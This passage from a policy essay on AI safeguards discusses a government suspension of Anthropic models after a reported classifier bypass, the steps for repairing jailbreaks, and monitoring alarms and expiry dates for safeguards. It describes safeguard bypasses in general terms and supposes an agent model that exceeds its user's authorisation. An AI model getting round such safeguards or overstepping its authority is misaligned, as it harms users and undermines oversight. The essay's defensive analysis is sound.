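The government didn't explain its concern in detail in its letter, so much of the public account of its case comes from Anthropic. In effect, the government treated one working bypass as enough reason to withdraw a model. Only guardrails that nobody can get round would meet that standard. AISI has broken every system it has tested, which suggests that no provider has such guardrails. In its statement on the day of the order, Anthropic argued that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases by leading developers.

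Anthropic also argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. It ran the tasks from the Amazon report on weaker models, and many of them found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that it tried on the exploit wrote the same demonstration. These included Anthropic's own small model, Haiku 4.5, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

This is good evidence that the reported outputs weren't dangerous, but weaker evidence about the technique, because prompts that expose an easy flaw in one program might expose a hard one in another. Anthropic says the technique revealed none of the abilities unique to Mythos and reached only into the safety margin. However, Anthropic's list of blocked tasks, published after the return, puts exploit development in a higher-risk group. By that list, at least one answer in the Amazon report looks like a real failure of the classifiers, even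 if an attacker could have got it elsewhere.

Checking users' identities in advance would have narrowed the suspension. Suppose the holders of a tenth of the example provider's million accounts had already shown a passport, and half of them were US citizens. Under such an order, the provider could have kept those 50,000 accounts running. The other 950,000 would still have lost access, including many held by Americans who had never uploaded a document. The early return of Mythos 5 to selected US organisations suggests that vetted customers are easier to reconnect. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, tells AI developers and their customers to evaluate whether they need controls on users' nationality.

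The example provider probably shouldn't collect a million passports in case of such an order, since a thief could steal the copies. It could offer the check to business customers who can't tolerate an interruption, and delete the documents once it has recorded the result. It would then have a group of known users if a government asked for a limited release. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that OpenAI received a request to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners.

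An agreed severity scale might have shortened the dispute. Anthropic's later scale would rate the bypass at the lowest level if other tools could already do everything it allowed. With that scale in place on 12 June, both sides would have known that the urgent job was to run the Amazon prompts on weaker models, and then to try them on harder code. But Anthropic drafted the scale after the order, and a government would be unwise to let a company score its own product. CAISI or another outside tester could do the scoring, following the card industry's rule on independent assessors. Officials with national security powers could still have ignored the result.

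### Repairing a bypass

When someone reports a bypass, the provider has to limit the harm while engineers build a proper fix. A retrained classifier takes time, but staff can lower a blocking threshold or strengthen the system prompt the same day. Anthropic planned in 2024 to keep the second option ready for jailbreaks that it couldn't patch immediately. For the example provider, a repair could go like this:

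1. Reproduce the bypass on the deployed product, and try it on weaker models to see whether it gives attackers anything new.
2. If it does, block the affected subject more broadly within hours.
3. Search the logs for people who used the bypass before the report. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly so that it can investigate jailbreaks, although this has cost it goodwill with customers.
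4. Write many variants of the attack, train the classifier on half of them and test it on the rest.
5. Rerun the old attacks and measure false positives on real traffic.
6. Remove the broad block once the new classifier passes.

The fourth step matters because a figure like "over 99 per cent" usually describes attacks that the engineers have already seen. Even 1 per cent getting through may be enough for someone who keeps trying, although Anthropic says that what still gets past its new classifier isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. An attacker who changes technique is the bigger worry, and the figure doesn't cover new techniques.

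A patch can also do more harm than the bypass it closes. The example provider gets 4 million coding queries a day. If a patch wrongly flagged one more in every thousand, it would inconvenience users 4,000 times a day, possibly to block something that a free model would do anyway.

Whether to keep the service running during the repair depends on how narrowly the provider can block. In the earlier estimate with 100 serious attempts a year, the unprotected model added $17.7 million of expected harm a year, or about $48,000 a day. Suppose a new universal jailbreak for biology removes the protection completely. If each lost answer costs an honest user 50 cents, the options are:

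| Action during the repair | Daily cost to honest users | Expected daily harm |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | $0 | $48,000 |
| Block all biology questions | $25,000 | $48,000, less what the block prevents |
| Suspend the whole service | $5 million | $0 |

Blocking biology is the best choice if it stops more than about half of the attackers, but it costs more than the harm it prevents if most of them can disguise their questions as something else. If the block stopped half the harm, suspending everything would become the better choice only when the expected harm passed about $10 million a day, roughly 200 times the figure in the table. A bypass that worked in every subject and let people do far more damage might reach that level. The table also spreads the harm evenly over the year, which overstates the danger of a one-day bypass, because making a weapon takes much longer.

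### How long a delay is useful

A safeguard becomes less useful as other models catch up, even if nobody bypasses it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes restricting the frontier, meaning whatever the best models can do at the time, from restricting a fixed capability, such as helping a novice to attack a power grid. The frontier keeps getting more expensive to reach, but the cost of reproducing a fixed capability drops quickly once a model has it. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster will often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later.

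Misuse usually depends on a fixed level of capability. Toner concludes that trying to keep dangerous models out of everyone's hands forever would require more and more surveillance and become less and less effective. She calls the period between the first capable model and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. For biology, her suggestions include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and building systems that detect outbreaks sooner. She also favours modest restrictions that lengthen the buffer, so her argument supports interim safeguards as long as somebody uses the time to prepare.

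The buffer may turn out to be too short. Toner warns that a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, or that infrastructure companies could be too slow to improve their security, so a provider can't count on a fixed number of months. The example provider also has little influence over DNA screening, but it can at least tell the people responsible what its model has begun to do.

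Toner puts the gap between closed models and open equivalents at "months or years". That range is too wide to plan with, and an average across benchmarks wouldn't help much because the gap differs from task to task. In the Fable 5 case, it was small. Moonshot usually publishes the weights of its Kimi models, and Kimi K2.7 could already do what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do, so blocking Fable 5 gained no time for that task. The gap was presumably longer for Mythos 5's rarer abilities.

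The example provider should therefore measure the gap on the tasks it worries about. It already has 40 questions about biological weapons. Each time a strong open-weight model is released, staff can test it on these questions with its refusals removed and compare its answers with their own model's. Experts have to judge the answers, but a rough comparison might take only a few days.

The gap affects what is worth building. The monitor that stopped 70 per cent of attackers in the earlier estimate avoided $25.4 million of harm a year, or about $2.1 million a month. Suppose the provider has it ready at launch and could replace it with a strong classifier in six months:

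| Months until an open model gives the same help | Harm the monitor avoids before either event | Months in which the classifier matters |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $6.4m | 0 |
| 12 | $12.7m | 6 |
| 24 | $12.7m | 18 |

With a gap of three months, only the cheap monitor arrives in time. The classifier may still be worth building for the provider's next model, which will have new abilities. The table is also based on the assumption that a safeguard becomes worthless as soon as an open model catches up. This is too pessimistic because many people who misuse a chat app won't learn to run a model themselves, and some will give up.

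### Choosing to wait

Some faults are a reason not to release a model yet. Suppose internal tests show, shortly before launch, that the example provider's next agent model sometimes goes beyond what its user has authorised. Filters on users' requests would do little to prevent this, because the fault is in what the model does after an honest request. Tight permissions could limit the damage, but customers often set those themselves. The provider would probably do better to hold the model back until it behaves reliably in those tests.

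Waiting can be the better choice even when a provider expects a good safeguard soon. In the first example, deploying with the 40 per cent filter was worse than withholding by 15 units a year. If a strong safeguard is six months away, deploying now is therefore 7.5 units worse than waiting. The provider may lose customers to competitors during those months, but the public loses only if the competitors' models are worse or less safe.

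Waiting is harder to justify if deployment speeds up the repair. Engineers learn from real traffic which harmless requests their classifier blocks and which attacks people try. A limited release to vetted customers can provide some of this information at much lower risk.

### Setting the date

The provider can calculate an end date from the amount of harm it will accept. If its safeguards leave expected harm of R a year and its board accepts a total of A, the safeguards may stay in place for at most A/R years. In the earlier estimate, the assistant with safeguards added $2.2 million of expected harm a year, so a board that accepted a total of $1.1 million would be approving the safeguards for at most six months.

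The same calculation gives a deadline for repairs. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak after two months, the provider will have used about $0.37 million of the allowance. Without protection, harm then accumulates at $17.7 million a year, so the remaining $0.73 million lasts 15 days. A block on biology that stopped half the attackers would extend this to 30 days. The dollar figures are very uncertain, but to do the calculation the board has to choose a limit before a bypass, when nobody is yet arguing to keep a popular product online.

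An alarm threshold should distinguish a real decline in detection from bad luck. Suppose the provider plants 20 test accounts every month and its monitors normally catch 88 per cent of them. If the alarm sounds when five or more accounts go undetected, there will be a false alarm in about one month in 12. If the detection rate has dropped to 60 per cent, the alarm has about a 95 per cent chance of sounding. A threshold of three would pick up smaller declines, but it would cause false alarms in more than four months out of ten, and staff would soon ignore them.

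The end date should take effect unless someone acts to extend it. Software can replace the model with its predecessor at midnight on the last day unless two directors have approved an extension based on new tests. The provider needs to include notice of this in customers' contracts, particularly if their own services depend on the model. It also has to practise the switch, because an old model that nobody has run for months may not start.

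The card standard's worksheet has fields for the constraint, the substitute, its objective, the added risk, the testing and the maintenance. A provider whose substitute falls short of the original also needs an owner, an alarm and dates. The example provider's entry could look like this, with invented test results:

| Field | Entry, opened 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|
| Risk | Someone with no biology training uses the chat app or API to get help with a biological weapon |
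| Missing control | A trained classifier that reads prompts and answers together |
| Why it is missing | Two engineers need until 31 May to build it, then a month to test it on live traffic without blocking |
| Substitute | A topic filter with a low blocking threshold; human review of accounts with three flags; a separate tier for vetted biologists |
| Status | Weaker than the missing control. The board accepts up to $1.1 million of expected added harm |
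| Evidence | In December, five paid testers each needed at least 230 hours to get usable answers to half of the 40 questions, counting time to replace banned accounts. With so few testers, up to 45 per cent of similar attackers might be quicker. The filter refuses about 5,000 harmless biology requests a day |
| Owner | J. Marsh, head of safeguards; K. Oduya when she is away |
| Independent check | An outside assessor who had no part in the design, in March and June |
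| Limits on growth | No new resellers, languages or agent tools for this model while the entry is open |
| Alarm level | Five or more of 20 planted accounts escape in a month, or anyone shows a bypass that takes less than 200 hours to find |
| Repair deadline | Block all biology questions outside the vetted tier within four hours of confirming a bypass; finish the repair within 14 days |
| Early review | An open-weight model answers the 40 questions as well as this one does |
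| Expiry date | 30 June 2027. An extension needs new tests and two directors' approval |
| Event that shuts the service | Reviewers confirm that a customer has got working help with a weapon, or a repair misses its deadline. Whoever is on call replaces the model with its predecessor on every product, without asking permission. Only the board can restore it |
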